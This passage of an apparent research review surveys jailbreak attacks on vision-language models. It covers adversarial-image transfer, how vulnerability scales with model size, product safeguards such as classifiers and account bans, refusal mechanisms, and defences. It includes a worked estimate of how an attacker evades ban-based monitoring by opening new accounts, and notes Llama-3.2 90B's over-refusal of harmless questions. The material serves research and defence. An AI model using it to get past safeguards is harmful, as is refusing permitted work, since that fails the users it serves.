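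This is an analogy that the proof doesn't cover, but it leads to testable predictions. Gupta and colleagues gave 100 small photographs to VLMs with vectors of the same length and compared the connectors' outputs. No two VLMs' connectors produced similar vectors. By the last layer of the language model, however, VLMs with the same language backbone represented the photographs very similarly.

Another experiment bypassed the connector by changing the vectors it passes to the language model instead of the pixels, and this attack did transfer to other VLMs. An ordinary user can't do this, because commercial services accept pictures, not the vectors made from them. But attacks transferred only when they bypassed the connector, which suggests that the connector was the obstacle. This explanation also fits the failed transfer from the one-stage VLM to its two-stage counterpart, where the backbones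 were the same but the connectors had developed differently.

The photographs were ordinary, and connectors might treat attack images differently. In the other experiments, vectors computed on one language model rarely worked on an unrelated one, which suggests that skipping the connector would help mainly when the language models are related.

A 2024 study by Rando and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that attacks transferred poorly between versions of Chameleon, a natively multimodal model with no separate encoder or conventional connector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these versions also represent images differently, but they tested only adapter-based VLMs. If they are right, their point about representations may hold generally, while their point about connectors applies only to some designs.

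### Transfer from one small model

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single image computed on one model, the 7B version of Qwen2-VL, increased harmful answers from several other open VLMs. This is evidence that pixel attacks can transfer between models that aren't closely related.

The attack also changes the wording of the request, so the image may not account for all of the attack's success. Cui and colleagues ran the text without the image on most of the models, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

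| Model | No attack | Attack's text only | Text and image | Added by the image (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B (attacked) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% | 62.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% | 35.4 |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% | 27.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% | 1.7 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4% | not reported | 30.4% | unknown |

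LLaVA-1.6 has the highest rate with the attack, but almost all of the increase comes from the text. The image makes a large difference on the two other Qwen models and on GLM-4.1V. The Qwen models come from the same developer, although Cui and colleagues say their training pipelines were distinct. GLM-4.1V is the clearest case of transfer in the table because it comes from a different developer.

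Across the five models that Cui and colleagues had not attacked directly, the attack raised the average success rate from 6.0% to 52.2% on AdvBench, from 40.6% to 71.1% on SafeBench, and from 35.1% to 58.5% on MM-SafetyBench. Requests in SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench often succeed without any attack, so the gains are better evidence of transfer than the success rates with the attack.

The judge was a HarmBench classifier, apparently the same kind that Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected. But Cui and colleagues also scored the AdvBench answers for usefulness with StrongREJECT, which uses a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 for GLM-4.1V. The attack therefore produced some useful answers, but the average scores were still low.

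Cui and colleagues also used two older attacks to compute images on Qwen2-VL. On the five other models, these images had average success rates of 5.6% and 5.2% on AdvBench, slightly below the 6.0% without an attack. These results, from a separate group and different models, support the earlier finding about older pixel attacks.

The results for commercial models were much weaker. The main test covered three low-cost models, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests.

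| Commercial model | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Average | 20.0% | 32.3% |

The percentages fit a set of about 50 requests. If so, the attack succeeded on five to seven more requests on each model. The success rate rose on all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect on each model is very uncertain. The split between text and image is also unknown.

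None of the three was a frontier model. A smaller test on two of the leading models of 2025 found no evidence of transfer: with the attack, the rate rose from 24% to 26% on GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fairly high rates without an attack suggest that many requests were mild, or that the classifier counted too many responses as successes.

Cui and colleagues' results show that attack images can transfer between VLMs that aren't near-copies, which readers of Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier paper might have ruled out. The results don't contradict that paper, which expressly doesn't claim that transferable image attacks are impossible and says that a different method of computing the images might have changed the outcome.

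They also give some reason to doubt the representation account. GLM-4.1V and Qwen2-VL have separately trained connectors, which on that account should have blocked the attack. Gupta and colleagues say that similar representations are one condition that allows transfer and that there may be others, but an account that allows for unspecified exceptions is hard to test. It would help to compare the vectors that represent the attack image after the connector in each model. If they were similar, the account could still hold. If not, the image would have to work in some other way.

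### Transfer, robustness and shared weaknesses

A failed transfer doesn't show that the target is robust, since all 30 of Schaeffer and colleagues' VLMs broke under a direct attack. In symbols, for any target,

success rate of the best possible image ≥ success rate of the transferred image

A transfer test measures how well attacks found on one model work on another. The result is only a lower limit on the second model's vulnerability, so a success rate of zero doesn't rule out high vulnerability. Outsiders usually can't compute a new attack directly on a closed model, so many failed images may mean only that nobody has found one that works.

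On SafeBench, one of the older pixel attacks that Cui and colleagues tried barely changed Qwen2.5-VL's rate, which was 15.2% with the attack and 14.3% without it, but pictures containing readable text raised the rate to 54.0%. Such pictures need no gradients, so the obstacles to transfer discussed above don't arise in the same way. Testing only transferred pixel attacks would have missed this weakness.

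A successful transfer doesn't show that two models share a weakness either. In the groups of eight VLMs, a single image worked on all eight, so any pair could have been reported as sharing a vulnerability. But the image had no effect on a ninth VLM that was just as easy to attack directly. Most likely, the search had fitted one image to eight separate weaknesses.

Testing on models that weren't used to compute the image rules out that possibility but leaves others. The target may comply with the altered text alone, as LLaVA-1.6 did, or the image may confuse it in a way unrelated to how it affected the first model. To show that an attack works on both models for the same reason, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see whether the transfer changes too. Gupta and colleagues' test comes closest to this, because their attack began to transfer when it skipped the connector and entered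 the model at a different point. The corresponding test for Cui and colleagues' image would be to retrain only the connector of Qwen2.5-VL and see whether the image still works.

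## How vulnerability changes with model size and in deployed systems

Commercial models are often much larger than the usual testbeds, and they run inside products that add filters and monitoring. A researcher who measures a 60% attack success rate on a 7B model may want to know what to expect from a 70B model in the same family, or from a product built on it. Most of the evidence on size comes from text-only models, and the results are mixed.

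### Two opposed effects of scale

A larger model may be better at recognising that a request is harmful, so it refuses more often. It may also be better at understanding a request that someone has disguised as a role play, a puzzle or a picture, so it can carry out requests that a small model would simply miss. For a disguised request, the two effects combine:

P(harmful answer) = P(understands the request) × P(doesn't refuse, given that it understands)

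Nearly every model understands an undisguised request, so the result depends mainly on whether the model refuses. When the request is disguised, both the model's chance of understanding it and its chance of refusing can change with model size. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Understands the disguised request | Doesn't refuse, if it understands | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 90% | 27% |
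| Medium | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Large | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |

The small and large models have almost the same rate for opposite reasons. Scale would seem to make models less safe if we tested only the small and medium models, and safer if we tested only the medium and large ones.

As with pictures that a weak model can't read, the second effect shows up only if a success requires a harmful answer.

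### Evidence from text models

All the studies in this part are text-only. Wang and colleagues tested two larger models, a 12B StableLM and a 14B Qwen3, in the same way as their 59 small ones. Of 70 undisguised harmful requests, 53 (75.7%) and 43 (61.4%) succeeded on two 1.6B StableLM models, and 13 (18.6%) succeeded on the 12B model.

The 12B model was more vulnerable than both small models to two attacks that wrap the request in an elaborate template. AutoDAN succeeded in 85.7% of cases on the 12B model, compared with 65.7% and 74.3% on the small models. SimpleAdaptive succeeded in 94.3% of cases on the 12B model, compared with 80.0% and 67.1%.

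The Qwen3 models cover more sizes, and they show how much the trend depends on the attack.

| Qwen3 model | Undisguised request | SimpleAdaptive | AutoDAN | Average of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% | 48.6% | 45.2% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 50.4% |
| 4B | 22.9% | 70.0% | 48.6% | 40.5% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 95.7% | 10.0% | 40.6% |

Undisguised requests succeed less often as the models grow, although the results for the three largest models differ by only three questions. SimpleAdaptive rises from 29 to 67 successes out of 70. AutoDAN's success rate rises and then falls sharply, much as in the invented example above. Between 4B and 14B, the average success rate barely changes, while the rates for the two template attacks change by 26 and 39 percentage points in opposite directions.

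Across the 59 small models, size had almost no relation to the average attack success rate (rank correlation +0.11, not significant). Larger models tended to be more vulnerable to AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. These figures pool 15 model families, so they mix differences in size with differences in data and training.

Some results suggest that small models resist complex attacks because they don't understand them. On MobiLlama 0.5B, undisguised harmful requests succeeded 52.9% of the time, while Crescendo, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns, succeeded on only one of 70 questions. Wang and colleagues had another model rate how relevant the answers were to the attacker's goal, and the model families that seemed most resistant to complex attacks gave the least relevant answers. Small models were also hard to jailbreak in languages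 with little training data, apparently because they barely understood the requests.

In the best-controlled comparison, Chang and colleagues gave models of three sizes the same type of pretraining data and the same safety training. The average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts fell from 78.4% at 150 million parameters to 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion. The share of the 3,212 prompts that the models refused every time rose from zero at 150 million parameters to 11.6% at 1 billion.

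These rates come from WildGuard's labels. Only about half of its non-refusal labels are right at 1 billion parameters, so the true rate there is probably nearer 26%. If only a third were right at 150 million, the corrected rate there would also be about 26% and the trend would disappear. That would require WildGuard to be considerably less accurate on the smaller models, so the decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A non-refusal rate also doesn't measure whether the larger models understood more of the disguised requests.

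Two other studies found different patterns. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) reports that an attack on models' reasoning succeeded more often on larger models than on smaller ones from the same families, by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no steady trend in three families. Vulnerability peaked at 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma.

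The two-factor account could explain peaks at medium sizes, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it. The Qwen2.5 peak may also come from the attack prompts. They used a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to write them, so the prompts might suit the 14B target particularly well.

Larger text models often refuse a larger share of undisguised harmful requests, at least within the families above. For disguised requests, whether larger models are more or less vulnerable depends on the attack and the range of sizes, so a trend from one attack does not reliably predict the trend for another.

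### Evidence from VLMs

There is much less evidence for VLMs. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced the TrustGen benchmark in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* and used it to test ten VLMs against five jailbreak attacks. In four pairs of related models, the larger model refused more often. The 90B version of Llama-3.2 refused 79.2% of the time on average, more than the 11B version and every other open model tested.

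Only the Llama pair has published parameter counts. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, the names and prices suggest which model is larger, but not by how much. The fourth pair is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Claude 3 Haiku is from an earlier generation, so the two may differ in safety training as well as size.

The pattern reverses in the same benchmark's privacy test, where the smaller model of each pair had the higher average refusal rate. The models received pictures containing private information, along with intrusive questions and an invented excuse for asking, and GPT-4o judged whether they refused.

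| Larger and smaller model | Refused more jailbreaks | Privacy refusals, larger model | Privacy refusals, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 90B and 11B | Larger | 82.9% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Larger | 56.7% | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Larger | 61.7% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash | Larger | 44.5% | 59.4% |

The two tests used different judges and different requests, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, all four pairs switched order, which would be odd if scale alone made VLMs refuse harmful requests. Huang and colleagues suggest that architecture and training methods matter for privacy too. For example, developers may have given some types of request more attention in one model than in another.

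The jailbreak average also combines different kinds of attack. In three of the five attacks, the picture shows readable words or a scene. For the other two, Huang and colleagues computed the image's pixels using MiniGPT-4 or a CLIP encoder, then gave the images to all ten models. For the larger models, those two results measure transfer, not robustness to a direct attack.

One of the pixel attacks reduced refusals mainly in Qwen2-VL 72B and GLM-4V-Plus. Huang and colleagues think the two models may connect their vision and language components similarly. They say that models such as GPT-4o couldn't understand the noisy images. They used Llama Guard, a classifier of unsafe content, to judge whether attacks worked, so a confused but harmless answer probably counted as a refusal.

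The average refusal rate covers five attacks, so a single attack can move it by as much as 20 percentage points. The 90B Llama model's higher average could come from more refusals under every attack or mainly from improvement on one, and the per-attack results are needed to tell which before crediting the model's size. Qwen2-VL is close to it in size, with 72 billion parameters, but had a lower average refusal rate.

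The 90B model may also refuse too much. In another TrustGen test, which asked models to choose between two harmless options, it often declined to discuss the topic. Huang and colleagues suspect that Meta's safety training made it too evasive.

Size is harder to define for a VLM than for a text model because its components can grow separately. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 use the same CLIP vision encoder, and nearly all the extra parameters are in the language model. The larger version may reason better about an image, but it starts from the same 576 image vectors, so it can't recover small print that the encoder failed to capture. In another family, the larger model might have a better encoder and read text that the smaller one misses.

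The Qwen3.5 series would allow a cleaner comparison because it has four small sizes, from 0.8B to 9B. Testing each size on requests given as text and as images, with harmless images as a control, would give a rough estimate of each factor in the formula above. The results would still depend on how Qwen trained each size.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Suppose a researcher wants to use Wang and colleagues' StableLM results to predict how often an imaginary 70B version would answer undisguised harmful requests. The simplest method draws a straight line through the two sizes on a logarithmic scale:

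rate = a + b × ln(size)

With the more vulnerable of the 1.6B models, the slope is

b = (0.186 − 0.757) / ln(12 / 1.6) = −0.571 / 2.015 = −0.283

and the prediction for 70 billion parameters is

0.186 − 0.283 × ln(70 / 12) = 0.186 − 0.283 × 1.764 ≈ −0.31

A rate of −31% is impossible. The line reaches zero at about 23 billion parameters and keeps falling. A logistic curve avoids this by using the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the rate between 0 and 1:

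ln(rate / (1 − rate)) = a + b × ln(size)

| Small model in the calculation | Its rate | Straight line at 70B | Logistic curve at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat | 75.7% | −31% | 2.3% |
| StableLM-2-Zephyr-1.6B | 61.4% | −19% | 4.0% |

A logistic curve can fit two points exactly whether or not the real relationship has that shape, so there are no data left to test the logistic results, even though they look plausible. A third StableLM model in the same study, with 3 billion parameters, provides a rough check. The two logistic curves predict rates of 58% and 46% for a model of that size, but the measured rate was 30%. The comparison isn't quite fair because the 3B model belongs to an earlier series, but a prediction for a 70B model would also have to hold despite any other changes its developer made.

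The small number of questions adds more uncertainty. With 13 successes out of 70, the 12B model's true rate could reasonably be between 11% and 29%. Even if the first logistic curve has the right shape and the small model's rate is exact, its predictions for the 70B model range from under 1% to about 7% across that interval.

The prediction also covers only one kind of request. The same calculation for AutoDAN, which worked better on the 12B model than on the small ones, gives a success rate of 92% or 94% at 70 billion parameters. Neither figure is very reliable, because AutoDAN's success rate fell sharply from the 4B to the 14B Qwen3 model.

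### Size and safety training

Developers rarely change only the size of a model. They may give the largest one more safety training because it will attract the most users, or train a small one to imitate a larger one's answers. The slope in the calculations above absorbs all of this. If safety training and size have separate effects that add up, then

measured slope = effect of size + effect of safety training × (difference in safety training / difference in ln size)

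Comparing two models that differ in both size and safety training cannot separate the two effects. A drop from 75.7% to 18.6% could come from size, safety training, or both. Size could even have increased vulnerability, with better safety training outweighing the increase.

Differences between models of the same size show how large the second term can be. The two 1.6B StableLM models differ by 14 percentage points on undisguised requests. In Wu and colleagues' text-only tests, attack prompts not yet optimised succeeded 39.6% of the time on the 7B Vicuna and 18.8% on the 7B Qwen2.5.

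For reference, Chang and colleagues also ran their jailbreak prompts on three versions of OLMo 2 1B, an open text model from Ai2. WildGuard labelled 24.8% of the answers as non-refusals after Ai2 had fine-tuned the model on example answers, 38.7% after further training on preferred answers, and 42.8% for the final version, after reinforcement learning. The later stages raised the non-refusal rate by 18 percentage points without changing the number of parameters, while going from 300 million to 1 billion parameters in the main experiment lowered it by 21 points.

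Comparing models from one family removes some of this variation, but models in the same family may still be trained differently. A better design applies the same safety training to several sizes, as Chang and colleagues did, and then repeats the experiment with different safety data. With two sizes and two safety datasets, a researcher can train four models and check whether the same data helps the larger model more. This is quite possible, since a small model may memorise examples of refusals without learning what makes the requests harmful.

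For VLMs, the researcher would also have to choose what to hold constant about the images. Training every model on the same safety images is easy, but a model that can't read them would learn little from them. Replacing its vision encoder would solve that problem but add another difference between the models. Keeping the same encoder while changing the language model would at least separate the effect of language model size from that of encoder size.

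### What a deployed product adds

A commercial chatbot may have several safeguards against harmful requests besides the model's own refusals. An input classifier checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also monitor an account's activity over time, ban users, and update any part of the system.

Sachdeva and colleagues encountered one of these layers when they tested a defence on GPT-4o. The Azure service they used to reach the model rejected the altered prompts, so they had no results for that defence on GPT-4o. To a customer, that rejection would be part of the product's safety, even though the model played no role in it.

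With a classifier on each side of the model, the chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is

P(request passes the input classifier) × P(model complies, given that it passed) × P(answer passes the output classifier, given that the model complied)

A test on a downloaded checkpoint estimates the model's compliance rate across all requests. The middle factor is the compliance rate on only the requests that pass the first classifier, which may also be the ones the model is least likely to recognise as harmful. The next table illustrates the effect with invented figures for a system with a single input classifier.

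| Requests | Model complies | Classifier misses the request | Harmful answer reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 undisguised | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 disguised | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| All 100 | 40% | 32.5% | about 21% |

The combined system's actual rate is about 21%, higher than the 13% given by multiplying the two overall rates (40% and 32.5%), because the disguise works on the model and the classifier at the same time. Researchers therefore can't calculate the combined rate from the model's compliance rate and the classifier's error rate without testing both on the same requests.

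Whether a classifier can catch an image jailbreak depends partly on which parts of the conversation it processes. If the harmful words are in the picture, an input classifier that processes only typed text receives an innocuous question. One that also processes images may catch the request, but it can misread them in the same ways as a VLM. An output classifier may still catch the harmful answer, because the answer is ordinary text regardless of how the request was made.

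Monitoring changes what an attack success rate means. Someone who attacks a downloaded model can try as often as he likes, so a success rate of 2% per attempt leads to an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Suppose instead that a product has the same 2% rate but detects 30% of attempts and bans the account the first time. The chance of a success before the ban is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30) = 6.25%

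The other 68% of attempts have no effect, and the attacker tries again. With 11 accounts, his chance of at least one success would rise to about 51%, so the ban's value depends on how hard it is to open a new account. An attacker who develops the image on an open model may need only one or two attempts on the product, which leaves much less for monitoring to detect.

The available comparisons between open models and commercial services can't separate the model's contribution from that of the service's other layers. In TrustGen, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 99.9% of the time on average, much more often than any open model. That result applies to the service as it worked at the time, and Huang and colleagues had no way to tell how much of it came from the model.

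The text-only transfer results from Wu and colleagues show a less consistent advantage for commercial models. Attacks developed on Qwen2.5-14B had an average success rate of 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 41.2% on the open Llama 3.1 8B. The commercial models' rates spanned 15.4 percentage points, while Gemini's was only 5 points below Llama's. Wu and colleagues list safeguards in the service, model size and safety training as possible reasons for the lower commercial rates, but say their experiments don't isolate any of them.

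Deployment can also make a model less safe, since a business may fine-tune it, give it access to tools, or let it read documents from strangers. Wang and colleagues did not test tool use, document retrieval or the routing of requests between models. Their rates measure how a model answers in a conversation, not what an agent built on it would do. The rate for the bare model is a much better guide to how a small model will behave on a phone, where it may run without filters.

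A provider can measure how much each layer contributes by running the same attacks with the classifiers on and off, and by counting how many harmless requests each setting blocks. Outsiders normally see only the combined result. That result can also become outdated quickly, because the provider may block a published attack the following week by updating a classifier, without retraining the model.

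## Whether explanations and defences carry over to other models

An attack success rate from a small VLM poorly predicts the rate for larger models or products, but the reason the small model failed may still apply to them. The best-known explanation from small testbeds is that training a language model to use images weakens the refusals it has already learned. If this is true of VLMs in general, developers of large models know what to repair.

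### Refusals lost in visual training

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three VLMs with the language models inside them: LLaVA-1.5 with the 13B Vicuna, Qwen-VL-Chat with the 7B Qwen-Chat, and InternLM-XComposer2 with the 7B InternLM2-Chat. The researchers asked each model 40 questions about prohibited topics, first plainly and then with each of four jailbreak prompts that had worked on ChatGPT. The VLMs answered every version twice, once with a related picture and once with a blank white image. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers by hand.

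All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than the language models they were built on. LLaVA-1.5 produced 27.5% more harmful content than Vicuna with jailbreak prompts and 6% more without them (both apparently in percentage points). Pantazopoulos and colleagues thought the most likely reason was forgetting, though they didn't test this. Visual training rewards good answers about images, and without examples of refusals a model may become less likely to refuse.

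Their comparison changes two things at once, because the VLM has different weights from the language model and also receives an image. The total difference splits into two parts:

(VLM with image − language model) = (VLM without image − language model) + (VLM with image − VLM without image)

Forgetting would show up in the first part on the right, but the study measured only the total. The blank image doesn't isolate forgetting either, because LLaVA-1.5 turns it into 576 vectors like any other image. With jailbreak prompts, blank images even led to more harmful answers than related images did.

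Later work gives more weight to the second part. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which the language model inside a VLM was almost as safe after visual training as before. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a blank image to harmful text requests raised the 7B LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate by 28.13% on one dataset. The weights are the same with and without the image, so forgetting can't explain that increase. Forgetting may still contribute to the model's overall vulnerability, as may harmful material in the visual training data, which the paper introducing the VLGuard safety dataset also identifies as a cause.

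In newer models, adding an image often changes the refusal rate only slightly, and sometimes raises it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten VLMs 472 harmful requests as text, with and without a harmful picture. Adding the picture changed the refusal rate by less than 4 percentage points in six of them. The rate fell by 14 points in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 11 in GLM-4.1V 9B, but rose by 5 in Gemma 4 31B and 10 in Qwen3-VL 2B. Li and colleagues chose requests that models usually refuse as text, so the results may not hold for borderline requests. They also didn't test the original language models, so the question of forgetting remains open for these models.

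### How an image moves a request away from refusal

A model predicts the first word of its answer from its activations at the last position of the input, so an image that makes a refusal less likely must change those activations. Zou and colleagues examined this change in the 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They gave each model a request with a picture, then the same request with a caption in place of the picture, to keep the content roughly the same.

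Subtracting the average activations for harmful text requests from the average for harmless ones gives a direction from "harmful" to "harmless". Subtracting the activations for the caption version of a request from those for the picture version gives the shift between the two versions. The cosine similarity between this shift and the harmless direction was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for requests the model refused. Blank images also shifted the activations towards the harmless side.

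A simple classifier trained on activations from text-only requests distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy. On requests with images, its accuracy fell to about 60%, and it labelled roughly 70% of the harmful ones as safe. Zou and colleagues concluded that images make VLMs underestimate how harmful a request is, an effect they call safety perception distortion.

Wei and colleagues object that this kind of evidence relies on requests whose harmful part has moved from the text into the picture, so the new wording may cause the jailbreak. Some harms, such as fraud, are also hard to recognise from a picture alone. They instead kept the harmful words in the text and added pictures. In three VLMs with 7B to 19B parameters, the activations formed separate groups for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered.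 Many of the harmful answers included warnings about danger or illegality. On their account, the models recognise the harm but don't refuse.

They measured how much an image contributes to this failure with

s = (activations with the image − activations without it) · d

where d has length 1 and points from the average refused request to the average answered one. In an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, the activations are (−2, 1) without the image and (1, 5) with it, and d is (1, 0). The image shifts the activations by (3, 4), so s is 3. Subtracting 3 along d gives (−2, 5). The first number is back where it was without the image, while the second keeps what the image added. Wei and colleagues use this subtraction as a defence, and apply it when s is more than 0.2 of the total shift's length. In the example the ratio is 3/5, or 0.6.

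The two accounts may be right about different requests. A model may miss harmful content that appears only in the picture, but harmful words in the text are hard to miss. The evidence that models recognise harmful inputs is weaker than it looks, however. Li and colleagues warn that a classifier can separate harmful from harmless inputs by their subject, such as weapons, without finding anything that the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

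Changing the activations is a better test. When Wei and colleagues shifted LLaVA-1.5's activations along the direction d, the model answered 68–80% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. So d affects refusals in LLaVA-1.5, regardless of what the model recognises.

### The distance between image and text vectors

The shift may begin before the language model processes anything. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that, in a 7B LLaVA model, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from one another. The language model therefore receives images from a different region than the inputs on which it learned to refuse. A larger gap after the first stage of visual training was associated with a greater loss of safety later.

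During that first stage, the paper's remedy trains the connector with an added penalty based on the distances between all pairs of image and text vectors, so the connector learns to place image vectors closer to text vectors. The gap also stayed smaller in deeper layers and after the second stage, in which the VLM learned to follow instructions about images.

The penalty experiment is better evidence than the correlation, because it changes the gap while keeping the backbones the same. The penalty could still improve safety for a reason other than the change in the gap, since it alters everything the connector passes on. Researchers can also run the experiment in this form only on a VLM whose developers train the connector separately.

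### Whether text and images use the same safety neurons

Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that cause refusals, where a neuron is a single number in one layer's activations. They studied ten VLMs, each with about a million neurons. The models range from 2B to 32B parameters, so this is one of the few mechanistic studies to cover both small testbeds and much larger models.

For text, the researchers compared activations on harmful requests that the model refused with those on harmless requests that it answered. This left about 2,000 candidates per model. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured the effect:

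effect = probability of starting a refusal before the change − probability after it

The researchers kept a neuron if its effect was clearly larger than that of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, the researchers silenced the ones they had found and searched again, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in successive rounds. For images, they repeated the search with harmful pictures and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown.

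The search found 48 to 130 text neurons in each model but at most nine image neurons. The table shows how often each model refused before and after the researchers silenced its text neurons.

| VLM | Text neurons | Image neurons | Refuses harmful text requests | Refuses harmful pictures with a neutral request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 105 | 1 | 85% → 13% | 62% → 38% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 48 | 4 | 93% → 6% | 56% → 30% |
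| Qwen3-VL 8B | 92 | 3 | 98% → 87% | 89% → 75% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 73 | 1 | 97% → 70% | 89% → 63% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 82 | 5 | 88% → 45% | 58% → 44% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 77 | 9 | 89% → 40% | 55% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 9 | 98% → 90% | 93% → 61% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 130 | 8 | 98% → 58% | 51% → 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 123 | 0 | 98% → 72% | 89% → 63% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 51 | 0 | 73% → 8% | 10% → 11% |

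Silencing the image neurons had almost no effect on refusals of the text requests. With harmful pictures, it lowered refusals in two of the eight models that had any image neurons and raised them in the other six, so these neurons don't reliably cause refusals.

Text neurons also help models refuse harmful pictures. On average, silencing these neurons removed about 30% of refusals of pictures and 47% of refusals of text requests. Li and colleagues call them the dominant pathway, which is fair compared with the image neurons, but more than half of all refusals remained. In some cases, silencing changed how the model worded its refusals more than whether it refused.

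The effect of silencing neurons differs a great deal within one model family, even from one size to the next. Results from Qwen3-VL 2B alone would suggest that 48 neurons control nearly all refusals of text requests, but silencing 92 neurons in the 8B version removed only about one refusal in nine. In all ten models, however, the search found many text neurons and few image neurons.

Li and colleagues also removed whole directions from the activations. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five directions for text lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, and removing 100 lowered them by only 7. For images, removing five directions lowered refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 53. They take this to suggest that text refusals depend on a few directions and image refusals on many. The claim about text is doubtful, because a drop of only 5 points leaves most of the refusal behaviour unexplained.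 For images, removing random directions also lowered refusals substantially, by 11 and 25 points.

An older finding about which harmful pictures get past refusals does not hold for newer models. In all five VLMs that Zou and colleagues tested, pictures of harmful words got past refusals more often than generated scenes did. With a neutral request, all ten of Li and colleagues' models refused pictures of harmful words more often than harmful scenes. InternVL3.5 8B, for example, refused 89% of the pictured words and 58% of the scenes. The studies used different requests and judges, but newer models may read the words well enough for their text refusals to apply.

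### What depends on the adapter-based design

Learning to use images can make a model forget its refusals only if it learned to refuse first, as LLaVA-1.5 did. Visual pretraining can't erase refusals in a natively multimodal model, because the model hasn't learned any yet. Its refusals may still work badly on images if its safety training contained only text.

The modality-gap account depends even more on the adapter-based design, because it attributes the problem to a training stage in which the connector adapts to a frozen language model. Image and text vectors could also lie far apart in a natively multimodal model for some other reason, but the remedy would have to apply to a different part of training. Researchers can test the representation-shift account on either design, because the test requires only a model that accepts the same request with and without an image.

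Li and colleagues class four of their ten models as natively multimodal: Gemma 4 31B, GLM-4.1V 9B and the two versions of Qwen3.5 9B. Silencing text neurons lowered refusals of text requests by an average of 35 points in these four models and 48 points in the six adapter-based ones, though the ranges were wide and overlapped. They conclude that the difference between text and image neurons doesn't come only from how developers add vision.

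The evidence for this is weaker than the number of models might suggest. All four have a separate vision encoder, and GLM-4.1V refused only 5.7% of the pictures used, which left almost no data for finding its image neurons. The study shows that the pattern extends to models trained on text and images together, but it did not test models without an encoder. Gemma 4 12B would be a good next test because it has no encoder and can be compared with its 31B relative, which has one.

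### Four defences on six VLMs

Besides comparing attacks, Weng and colleagues tested whether defences work on more than one VLM. They used six attacks, three based on readable pictures and three on altered pixels, and four defences:

- VLGuard fine-tunes the VLM on examples of safe answers to harmful images and requests.
- AdaShield adds a written instruction that tells the model to check for harmful content.
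- CIDER removes noise from the image and checks whether its similarity to the request changes, which would suggest altered pixels.
- JailGuard rotates the image at random and checks whether the model's answers disagree.

VLGuard reduced the success rate of every attack on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 to zero. On Qwen-VL, the same training data lowered the average success rate only from 16.7% to 12.7%. JailGuard's results also depended on the model. It reduced one pixel attack's success rate from 45.5% to 15.5% on InstructBLIP, but only from 48.5% to 46.5% on LLaVA-1.5. AdaShield brought nearly all attack success rates close to zero, but the researchers tested it only against readable pictures.

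Weng and colleagues measured usefulness with MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions about images, to catch defences that refuse too much. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| VLM | No defence | VLGuard | AdaShield | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
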